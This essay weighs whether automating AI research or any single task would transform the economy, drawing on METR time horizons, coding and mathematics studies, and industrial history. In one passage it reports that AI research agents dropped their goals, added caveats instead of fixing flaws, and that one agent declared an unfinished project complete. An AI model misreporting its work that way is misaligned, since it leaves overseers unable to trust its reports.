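METR's "time horizon" expresses an AI model's ability as the length of task it can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then ran each AI agent about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

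- chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one-half at zero, so a model has an even chance of succeeding at a task as long as its horizon.

The horizon doubled about every seven months. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few hard tasks. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model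 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. A tenfold increase in the horizon may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

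Kwa and colleagues also found that different models tend to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. This suggests a common scale of difficulty, which fits the idea of a general ability that rises over time. But the correlation is between models rather than between tasks, and a common scale also implies that models would master tasks in order of difficulty. Task length alone doesn't determine that order. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

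Epoch AI's Capabilities Index likewise combines many benchmarks into one score, which is useful only if results on them mostly rise together. This correlation can exaggerate how much the tasks have in common, because any two scores that improve over the years will be correlated across old and new models. A model with a high score may also still not be competent at a whole job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a trial of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

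### How far apart the domains are

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the measure to nine existing benchmarks. The horizons are now out of date, but the differences between domains are still informative:

| Domain | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
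| Tesla's self-driving software | measured differently | about 20 months |

A hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings, and METR put computer use only about two years behind the leading group. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, which is good evidence that progress was broad.

METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Closing a thousandfold gap takes ten doublings, which is a little over three years at four months each and almost six years at seven months each. Both are far shorter than the 55 years between the first task and the last when the five tasks were independent. At self-driving's pace, ten doublings would take nearly 17 years. When the last task is automated therefore depends mainly on whether the lagging domains improve as fast as the others, and METR had few of those to study.

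Even within a single occupation, AI agents do some tasks much better than others. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI figures showing that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve models. Yet success rates on shorter and longer tasks rose together between March and the autumn of 2026, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved.

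METR's newer tests show a similar split between work that can be checked and work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin stresses other omissions, which METR acknowledges. The original tasks involved no other agents, and few of them required careful use of scarce resources or penalized mistakes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks AI can do reliably grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied. These criticisms suggest that the gap between the easiest and hardest desk work is wider than benchmarks indicate.

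### Waves and tides

Tasks could also be automated in groups. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two patterns. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow set of tasks, then moves on to the next set. In a rising tide, it improves gradually at many tasks at once.

The study started with the American government's catalogue of what workers do and kept tasks for which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. This left 6,648 tasks that were at least partly text. Each of 41 models attempted some of them, and people with experience of the job gave more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager could use the result without edits. The models reached that standard 60% of the time, matched an average worker 50% of the time and did better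 than one 27% of the time.

The results look like a rising tide, with newer models improving by about the same amount on short and long tasks. When a task takes a person ten times as long, a 60% success rate falls to about 53%, compared with about 17% at the slope METR typically finds on its software tasks. Part of the difference may come from how each study defines success, since a rater can accept an imperfect memo but a program that fails its test counts as a failure.

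Average success rates ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that rate, legal work would reach 69% in less than two years. This is the best evidence that AI is improving at text-based tasks across the economy at the same time, although some individual tasks may lag far behind the averages.

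If the trend continues, leading models will do most of these tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, though Mertens and colleagues treat this as a fast scenario. That may still be too unreliable for a whole job. If a job has 20 tasks and failures are independent, a model that succeeds 97% of the time on each task will get all of them right 54% of the time, and one that succeeds 88% of the time will do so 8% of the time.

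### Physical work

Almost all of this evidence is about work on computers. Mertens and colleagues excluded purely physical tasks, so the high score for installation and repair covers tasks such as writing up a fault, not fixing it. METR notes that management and nursing are the most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that its benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. Self-driving, the only physical skill in its comparison, improved the most slowly.

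Better AI software might automate desk work without automating physical work. Sanders pointed out in 2023 that plenty of intelligent people would operate robots remotely for very low wages, yet companies hardly ever employed them to do so. This suggests that the robots' bodies were a large part of the problem, as well as their software. If so, AI could do nearly all desk work many years before it could do nearly all work. His critic replied that sufficiently capable AI could get more out of existing bodies and would speed up the research needed to build better ones. If the critic is right, the same advances in AI would lead to the automation of both kinds of work, with a delay for physical work while companies design and build the machines.

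## What has followed where one kind of work was automated first

AI is much further along in mathematics and programming than in physical work, most of which people still do, so those two fields offer an early test of the rival views. If automating one kind of work can be enough for transformation, AI should have large effects once it masters the right kind. If weak links dominate, each gain should have a smaller overall effect because it still depends on work that people do.

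### Mathematics

According to the programmer Willison (2026), OpenAI reported in August 2026 that an unreleased model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The main result on each had seen no progress for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's account, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people used the same model to write up the arguments, and the model then put them into a form that a computer can check.

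AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates that conjectures listed on Wikipedia have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that an open conjecture has an even chance of being resolved within the next century. At that rate, it would take about 14 years on average for the first of ten open conjectures to be resolved. AI Impacts warns that its estimate is probably biased.

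Each solution also cost less than $2,000. Willison points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success, so the ten successes may make AI look cheaper and more reliable than it is.

Much less has changed outside mathematics. The clearest effect is in cryptography, which relies on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. Willison notes that Anthropic had just used Claude to find cryptographic weaknesses, at a cost of $100,000. There is no sign yet that the solved mathematical problems have created an industry or raised output.

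One explanation is that a lack of proofs wasn't holding other fields back. An engineer can rely on a formula that has passed every numerical test, even if no one has proved it. Mathematicians also value problems for their depth as much as for their uses, so a problem can stay open for decades without anyone outside the field needing the answer.

The other explanation is that mathematical results can take a long time to find uses. RSA, an encryption method from 1977, rests on a theorem that Euler published in 1763. Suppose, much more optimistically, that all ten solutions will eventually matter outside mathematics, and that each has an even chance of doing so within ten years, with the same chance every year. After four months, there would be only about a one-in-five chance that any of them had had an effect. The lack of visible effects so far is therefore very weak evidence that there won't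 be any.

These results in pure mathematics count against the idea that AI able to reason far better than people would quickly change everything else. Barnett's forecast depended on a similar step, from good artificial reasoners to transformation, and he was right to call it questionable. The results don't refute the stricter view that automating one task is enough, any more than AI's victory at Go did, because few people who hold that view had pure mathematics in mind.

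### Programming

Programming is a better test because researchers can count its output at several stages, from lines of code to finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't, and measured the effect on "commits", or saved sets of changes to a program. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

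Coding output rose more than software releases or usage. MIT Sloan reports that the extra coding led to 50% more projects but only 30% more releases, the versions that developers publish for people to use. For interactive agents, IT Brew reports a wider gap, with 741% more lines of code but 20% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage didn't rise.

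Demirer and colleagues interpret this pattern as a weak link. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for tasks in general. In the weak-link formula, if AI did unlimited amounts of half the work of making software and developers did the other half as before, output would rise by 26%, close to the 30% that the study found. If developers spent all the time they saved on the other half, output would rise about two and a half times. The same elasticity is therefore consistent with either a small permanent gain or a much larger one that developers haven't reached yet, depending on how well they can reorganise their work.

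*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one such reorganisation at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues usually review before it joins the main program. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

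| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

AI accounted for only part of the doubling. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

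The effect did seem to grow. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and had doubled after nine months. A study that ended after a few weeks would have missed most of the gain, so the 30% rise in releases may also be an early reading. The gain was also larger in newer code, at 44% in collections created since the start of 2022, compared with about 12%, which was not statistically significant, in older ones. If old systems are holding AI back, its effect could keep growing for years as companies replace them.

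However, code review became a weak link. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company responded mostly by having AI do the reviewing, and people approved more changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But reversals don't capture slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. If the less closely reviewed code proves sound, human review was a bottleneck that the company could remove within a year. If not, later problems will offset some of the apparent gain.

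Neither study measures how much the extra software is worth. The flat usage in app marketplaces suggests a limit that no coding tool can remove, since people have only so many hours to spend on apps. That limit doesn't apply to software that runs a factory or a bank, which mostly isn't sold in such marketplaces. Demirer and colleagues' results are good evidence of a weak link when they measured it, and He and colleagues' results suggest that at least part of it is temporary. To find out how much, researchers would need to see whether releases keep rising among developers who have used autonomous agents for several years, but nobody has used them for that long.

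### Whether AI research is one task

AI research, the usual candidate for a single task whose automation would be enough for transformative AI, consists of several tasks. Researchers choose a question, design experiments, write and run code, and interpret the results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes how OpenAI divides its coding agents' work into six similar phases, using a framework from Epoch AI. Tasks that are hard to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time at OpenAI and could limit progress.

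AI automation has gone furthest in writing and running code. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found that agents could do all the engineering for two research projects without human help. They also cite OpenAI's July announcement that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. They note that OpenAI's 81-page technical document on the models doesn't mention this contribution.

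Designing experiments is harder to test, because a model with good ideas might still write bad code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two skills by having the model under test propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, did all the coding. The test covered eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model, and each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard.

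Each model's multiplier measures how efficiently it used computing time relative to an expert. If an expert needs 20 hours to reach a result that a model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' attempts cost $9,123. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

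The quality of the final results, by contrast, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are probably compatible because progress slows during each run. Late in a run, a slightly better result can take many more hours, so a model that gets slightly better results can save a lot of computing time. Which trend matters more depends on whether AI research is mainly short of computing time or of better ideas.

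TasteVal also provides little evidence about new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no truly new component in them, but there was none in the experts' submissions either, most of which combined known methods. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough to invent something new. The models had a clearer weakness in judging results. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored any smaller improvement, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance.

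Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects rather than single tasks. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credits for experiments. The original authors graded the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rejected both.

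The agents' first ideas were good and closely resembled the original authors' own. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Other AI systems reviewed the work and pointed out many of the problems that the authors later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. They also left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* adds that one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.

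Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, helped lead the study. Still, bias alone is unlikely to explain scores this low, and a second trial on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems.

Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a co-author of the study, has argued that completing a project takes more than doing the tasks it contains. Someone also has to decide what the tasks are, make sure the pieces fit together and notice when the plan no longer makes sense. When a test gives an AI system one well-defined task at a time, the test's designers have already done this work. This would explain how models can beat experts in TasteVal, where Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problem and the measure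 of success, and still fail when they have to manage the whole project.

### The case that automation is close

People who expect AI research to be automated soon can accept all these results but argue that the failures come from older models. Claude Opus 4.8, which failed Kirgis and colleagues' test, had a multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, below the human experts. Opus 5.5 is almost three times as efficient. If judgment over a whole project improves at a similar rate, the two rejected papers will soon be out of date as evidence.

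There is also evidence that agents can question their instructions and earlier findings. Hugging Face, a company that shares open AI models, gave an agent 11,000 hours of chip time to find the best mixture of training data for a small model that handles images and text. The model scored 62.8% with the agent's mixture, up from 58.8% with the one the company's own researchers had used more than 200,000 hours to find. The agent also challenged some of the researchers' earlier conclusions and found flaws in the tests. But Hugging Face had fixed the goal and the score in advance, so this still doesn't test whether an agent can choose which question to work on.

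METR found that progress inside Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement). METR would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it isn't confident about this. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation puts full automation less than a year away. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

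Jaffe and Sherburn also put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model. The chance that better experimental judgment alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues and that judgment improves as fast on leading companies' huge experiments as it does on a single chip.

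Even Anthropic's figures suggest a weak link. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, staff using the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If individuals work 12 times as fast but the company progresses only twice as fast, most of the gain is lost along the way, much as it is between commits and releases. Staff may also be overestimating their own gains. NDTV notes that METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, the kind AI does best, so it doesn't conflict with the failures on open-ended research.

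Anthropic has also claimed, according to The Decoder, that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. Even a percentage that low doesn't show that the research is close to fully automated, because the figure counts every decision equally. If people still make the few choices that determine what everyone else works on, those choices could be the weak link. Outsiders can't check this, because what is publicly known about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out.

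### What the views predicted

Those who think automating AI research would be enough predict a transformation after AI can do all of that research. AI can't yet, so their main prediction is untested. The failures on open-ended projects count against treating research as a single task that a model either can or can't do, and against forecasting automated research directly from good scores on research benchmarks. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks that even with full automation, the feedback loop would be five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. No result so far can settle whether that is right.

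On the view that nearly all tasks must be automated, gains in one kind of work should mostly fade before reaching the wider economy. Programming and mathematics fit this prediction well. The speed-up at Anthropic fits it worst. In their joint statement, supporters of *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agreed that automating part of AI research would speed it up, but not dramatically. A doubling while people still direct the work is at least close to dramatic. Anthropic itself had chosen two years of progress in one year as the threshold for stronger safeguards.

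On the large-share view, AI's effects depend on how much of the economy it reaches. Software is a small part of American output and mathematical research a far smaller one, so the view predicted little effect from either field. The absence of an economic upheaval is therefore consistent with the view but doesn't test it. The evidence bears more on Erdil and Barnett's version, since they expected AI to displace workers across many industries before it took over research. So far, AI has sped up AI research at one leading company before changing most other occupations. But it has done so mainly by assisting researchers, so their prediction about full automation could still be right.

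Months of data can't rule out long delays. He and colleagues compare their company's slow start to the 1970s through the 1990s, when firms spent heavily on computers but productivity rose only where they also reorganised their work and trained people in new skills. OpenAI's ten solutions are about four months old, and the study of software releases dates from May 2026. If AI takes as long as computers did to change how firms work, a permanent weak link and a slow transformation would look much the same today.

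## How rare transformative events have been, and what caused them

Over thousands of years, there have been only two transformative events on the scale that Karnofsky chose, the agricultural revolution and the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compare them with later changes, using estimates of world output and of the capacity to wage war since 2000 BC. Both measures turn sharply upwards during the industrial revolution, and no single technology has affected them as broadly as that revolution did.

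Looser definitions give longer lists:

| What counts as an event | Number | Events |
|---|---|---|
| A change in how people produce nearly everything | 2 | Agriculture, industry |
| The same, plus the origin of humans | 3 | Humans, agriculture, industry |
| A cluster of new technologies since 1770 | 5 | Coal and steam; factories and railways; steel and electricity; synthetic materials and electronics; computers and telecommunications |
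| A general-purpose technology | 24 | From the domestication of plants to nanotechnology |

The five clusters come from Robert Ayres, whose work Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone summarise. Ayres treats the first two, between 1770 and 1850, as the industrial revolution, and the third, between 1860 and 1900, as possibly a second. The IMF's magazine *F&D* (2025) also describes further revolutions after the first industrial one, each associated with new technology. By these counts, a revolution comes every few decades, but most are much smaller than the change Karnofsky had in mind.

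The origin of humans was certainly a large enough change to count as transformative, but it fits the definition awkwardly, because a transformative event is a change in how people live and there were no people before it. Those who include it usually do so as evidence that a small gain in intelligence can have an enormous effect, since humans are close to other hominids in evolutionary terms but vastly more successful in some ways. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the activities humans excel at, and that humans may owe their success less to greater individual intelligence than to language, which lets a group share what its members discover.

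### Dates and growth

People began domesticating plants and animals between about 9000 and 7500 BC. Nobody recorded output then, so population is the best available measure of growth. The world had perhaps 4 million people before farming and between 170 and 300 million by AD 1, which implies growth of about 0.04% a year. Growth before farming must have been much slower. Even if humanity had started with a single couple 300,000 years ago, growth of only 0.005% a year would have been enough to reach 4 million. Farming therefore raised the growth rate at least roughly eightfold. Most of the extra food supported a larger population rather than raising living standards.

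The industrial revolution began in Britain in the second half of the 18th century. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, gives these annual growth rates, where total factor productivity again means the part of output that more inputs can't account for:

| Period | Total output | Output per worker | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | 1.2% | 0.43% | 0.32% |
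| 1800–1830 | 1.6% | 0.31% | 0.38% |
| 1830–1860 | 2.3% | 0.92% | 0.64% |

These rates are low by modern standards. In the 50 years after 1770, output per worker rose by only 16%. Economic historians once thought growth had sped up much more sharply. A 1962 estimate put the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830 at 1.3% a year, about four times the current estimate for that period.

Population growth and wages give a clearer sign of a fundamental change. Before the industrial revolution, the British economy could support population growth of just under 0.5% a year without a fall in wages. Between 1770 and 1820, the population grew by 1.13% a year. Crafts calculates that in earlier times this growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead, real wages rose by about 12%.

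In *Slouching Tweetstorm*, the economic historian Brad DeLong dates the turning point a century later, to around 1870, because that is when the world began to leave the poverty of the previous ten thousand years. The date of the industrial revolution thus depends on whether one defines it by the start of sustained invention or by the effect of that invention on most people's lives.

### How much steam contributed

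The simplest explanation of the industrial revolution is the steam engine, which James Watt greatly improved in 1769. If one machine transformed the world, that would be a good precedent for the view that automating one task is enough for transformative AI. Crafts (2003) tested this explanation in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* by estimating how much steam added to British growth.

He used growth accounting, which multiplies the growth of an input by its share of national income. Between 1800 and 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but steam engines earned only about 0.4% of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.016 percentage points of growth a year. Crafts then added the savings as steam power itself became cheaper, which he took to be zero in those years. For the period after 1830 he also added the contribution of railways. His 2020 paper gives higher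 figures for the later periods:

| Period | Steam's contribution to annual growth in output per worker (2003 estimate) | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 points | 0.01 points |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 points | 0.02 points |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 points | 0.20 points |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 points | 0.41 points |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 points | 0.31 points |

Steam accounted for about 6% of the growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and about a fifth between 1830 and 1850. Its largest contribution came roughly a century after Watt's patent.

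Steam spread slowly because early engines were expensive to run. In a Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Steam did not supply as much power to the British economy as water did until 1830. Engines before Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal to do the work his did with 12.5 pounds. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the mid-19th century, but they required better boilers, which became economic for textile mills only in the 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into high pressure after 1850, when advances in the theory of heat explained why it worked. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

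Crafts acknowledges that growth accounting measures what steam contributed, not how much slower growth would have been without it, and that it leaves out any benefits steam brought to other technologies. Crafts argues that these benefits were negligible before 1850. Inventors had developed the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and canals had allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow before railways arrived. After 1850 the benefits may have been much larger, as better engines and steamships allowed factories to concentrate and countries to specialise.

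These estimates make it very unlikely that steam started the industrial revolution, but they don't show that later growth could have happened without it. The economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar take a similar view in *Economic Transformations*. According to a review by the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006), they consider steam a relatively minor factor between 1760 and 1830. They also warn against judging a technology by its immediate effect on productivity, since many of its uses may come much later.

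### Coal, science and institutions

Another explanation is cheap coal. In the best-known version, the economic historian Robert Allen argues that British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so machines that burned coal to save labour paid for themselves in Britain first. This helps explain where steam power started, but it explains less well how the engines improved. Crafts notes that engineers pioneered the high-pressure engine in the tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was very expensive and saving it mattered most.

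A third account stresses how people made inventions. Lipsey and his co-authors argue that Europe developed modern science while China and the Islamic world did not, partly because Europe's self-governing universities preserved and added to earlier scholars' knowledge. Mokyr disagrees with some details but shares the main conclusion. He thinks the industrial revolution would have ended, as earlier bursts of prosperity had, if useful knowledge hadn't kept growing.

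Patents give some support to this account. Crafts's *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021) cites a study that ranked English patents from 1702 to 1841 by quality. Half of the top 0.5% came by 1794, but half of all patents came after 1823. The major breakthroughs tended to come earlier, and many smaller improvements followed as productivity growth began to rise. Crafts concludes that the industrial revolution was essentially the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run.

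This is the closest historical parallel to the claim that automating research would be enough, since a better way of doing research improved everything else. The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* quotes Crafts suggesting that AI could be the basis of a fourth industrial revolution if it makes research and development more productive. But the parallel also suggests that the gains could come slowly. The new method of invention took decades to raise growth by even half a percentage point, because each invention still had to be improved, built and adopted.

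It is also debatable whether a method of invention counts as one cause, since it required universities, experiments, skilled craftsmen and some way for people to learn of one another's discoveries. DeLong credits the world's escape from poverty after 1870 to a combination of globalisation, the industrial research laboratory and the modern corporation, which emerged together. A research laboratory can produce inventions, but a company has to turn them into products, and trade allows the company to sell them to the world.

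Single-cause explanations of the Industrial Revolution fit the evidence best when they define the cause very broadly. The steam engine, a specific machine, does not explain the early decades. "Science" or "a culture of invention" does better, but partly because it covers so much. Britain industrialised first and other countries could then copy it, so there is no independent second case for testing which of Britain's advantages were necessary.

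People started farming independently in the Middle East, China, the Americas and elsewhere within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age. They had foraged for hundreds of thousands of years before that, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, and a warmer, more stable climate is the obvious common cause. But people also needed plants and animals they could domesticate and ways to store food between harvests, and in some places they had settled in villages before they farmed. A combination of conditions therefore seems a better explanation than a single cause here too, although this combination occurred more than once.

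### Twenty-four general-purpose technologies

Most important technologies have not caused a transformative event. Lipsey and his co-authors list 24 general-purpose technologies, which start with much room for improvement and eventually find many uses across the economy, with many effects on other technologies:

| Period | Technologies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before AD 1 | Domestication of plants, domestication of animals, smelting of ore, wheel, writing, bronze, iron | 7 |
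| Middle Ages to 1600 | Water wheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing | 3 |
| Late 18th and 19th centuries | Steam engine, factory system, railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity | 6 |
| 20th century | Motor vehicle, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology | 7 |
| 21st century | Nanotechnology | 1 |

The list includes machines as well as methods of organising work, such as lean production, which means running factories with little stock or waste. Only four of the entries are closely connected to the start of a transformative event: the domestication of plants, the domestication of animals, the steam engine and the factory system. The other 20 include writing, which helped the first states keep records, and printing, which made books cheap. Both changed societies profoundly without causing anything like the later acceleration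 in growth.

The length of the list depends on judgement. Mokyr asks why it includes the wheel but not the screw, the pulley or the lever, which are also parts of many machines. He distinguishes electricity, an input into many kinds of production, from a ship, which does only one thing, even though it can carry almost any cargo. He also doubts that "factory production" is specific enough to count as a technique. Stricter criteria would shorten the list and looser ones could make it much longer, but neither change would add to the two transformative events.

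Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes general-purpose technologies from "revolutionary" ones. General-purpose technologies usually lead to broad economic, military and political changes, but gradually and unevenly, because many obstacles slow them down. Garfinkel thinks that AI is becoming a general-purpose technology and could also turn out to be a revolutionary one.

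### Steady growth through electricity and computers

Jones reports that income per person in the United States has grown at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years. During that time the country adopted electricity, motor vehicles, mass production, computers and the internet, but none of these technologies permanently raised the growth rate.

This doesn't mean that they contributed little. Crafts cites estimates that information technology accounted for half of the growth in American output per worker between 1974 and 1990, and for nearly three-quarters between 1996 and 2001:

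| Period | Growth in output per worker, per year | Part due to information technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 1.36% | 0.68 points |
| 1991–1995 | 1.54% | 0.87 points |
| 1996–2001 | 2.43% | 1.79 points |

Growth did rise by about a percentage point in the late 1990s, but the rise didn't last. A technology can supply most of an economy's growth without raising the growth rate if the contribution of older technologies fades at the same time. Growth can stay steady for a very long time as new technologies replace old ones in this way. Crafts describes a typical life cycle in which a general-purpose technology adds almost nothing to growth at first, adds the most several decades later, and then runs out of new uses. Electricity gave American growth its main boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened, and steam took about 80 years to do the same in Britain.

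The steady 2% growth rate may show that even very large inventions don't speed up growth, or that growth would have slowed without a series of them. The second interpretation fits Jones and Tonetti's estimate that most American productivity growth since 1950 depended on automating new tasks. Both interpretations are reasons to doubt that one more general-purpose technology would raise growth permanently.

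Steady growth can still transform lives. At 2% a year, income per person rises almost twentyfold in 150 years. But no single technology caused that rise, and people experienced it as a long series of changes.

### Spinning, weaving and farming

The cotton industry shows that automating a task can leave economic growth almost unchanged. Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning machine in 1769, and machines then took over spinning, which had occupied many people. Yet British output per worker grew by only 0.43% a year between 1770 and 1800 and 0.31% a year between 1800 and 1830.

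Cheap yarn made weaving the bottleneck in cloth production, because weavers still used hand-operated looms. According to figures that Crafts cites, the number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Their money wages rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. The power loom then automated weaving as well. Wages had fallen back to 75 pence by 1830, and only 43,000 handloom weavers remained in 1850.

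Growth in output per worker rose to 0.92% a year between 1830 and 1860, but weaving can explain only a small part of this. The British workforce in 1820 was about six million, so the weavers made up about 4% of it. If machines had replaced them all and they had found equally productive work elsewhere, total output would have risen by about 4%, or only 0.13% a year over the 30 years to 1850. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed just 13.4% of workers, and most of the economy still used traditional methods.

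American farming is a much larger case. About 40% of American workers worked on farms in 1900, compared with about 2% in 2000. Farming Portal's *From tractors to ChatGPT* attributes the decline to electricity, machinery and fertiliser, among other changes. The share of workers available for everything else rose from 60% to 98%, an increase of just over three-fifths. Even if output outside farming had risen in proportion, this would have added at most half a percentage point a year to growth over the century. That is a very large contribution from one kind of work, but it took a hundred years, and growth stayed near 2%.

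These cases fit the weak-link model but are less informative about research. Machines that spin or harvest don't find new things to automate, so neither case tests whether automating a task that improves all the others would have a larger effect.

### Sudden jumps in technology

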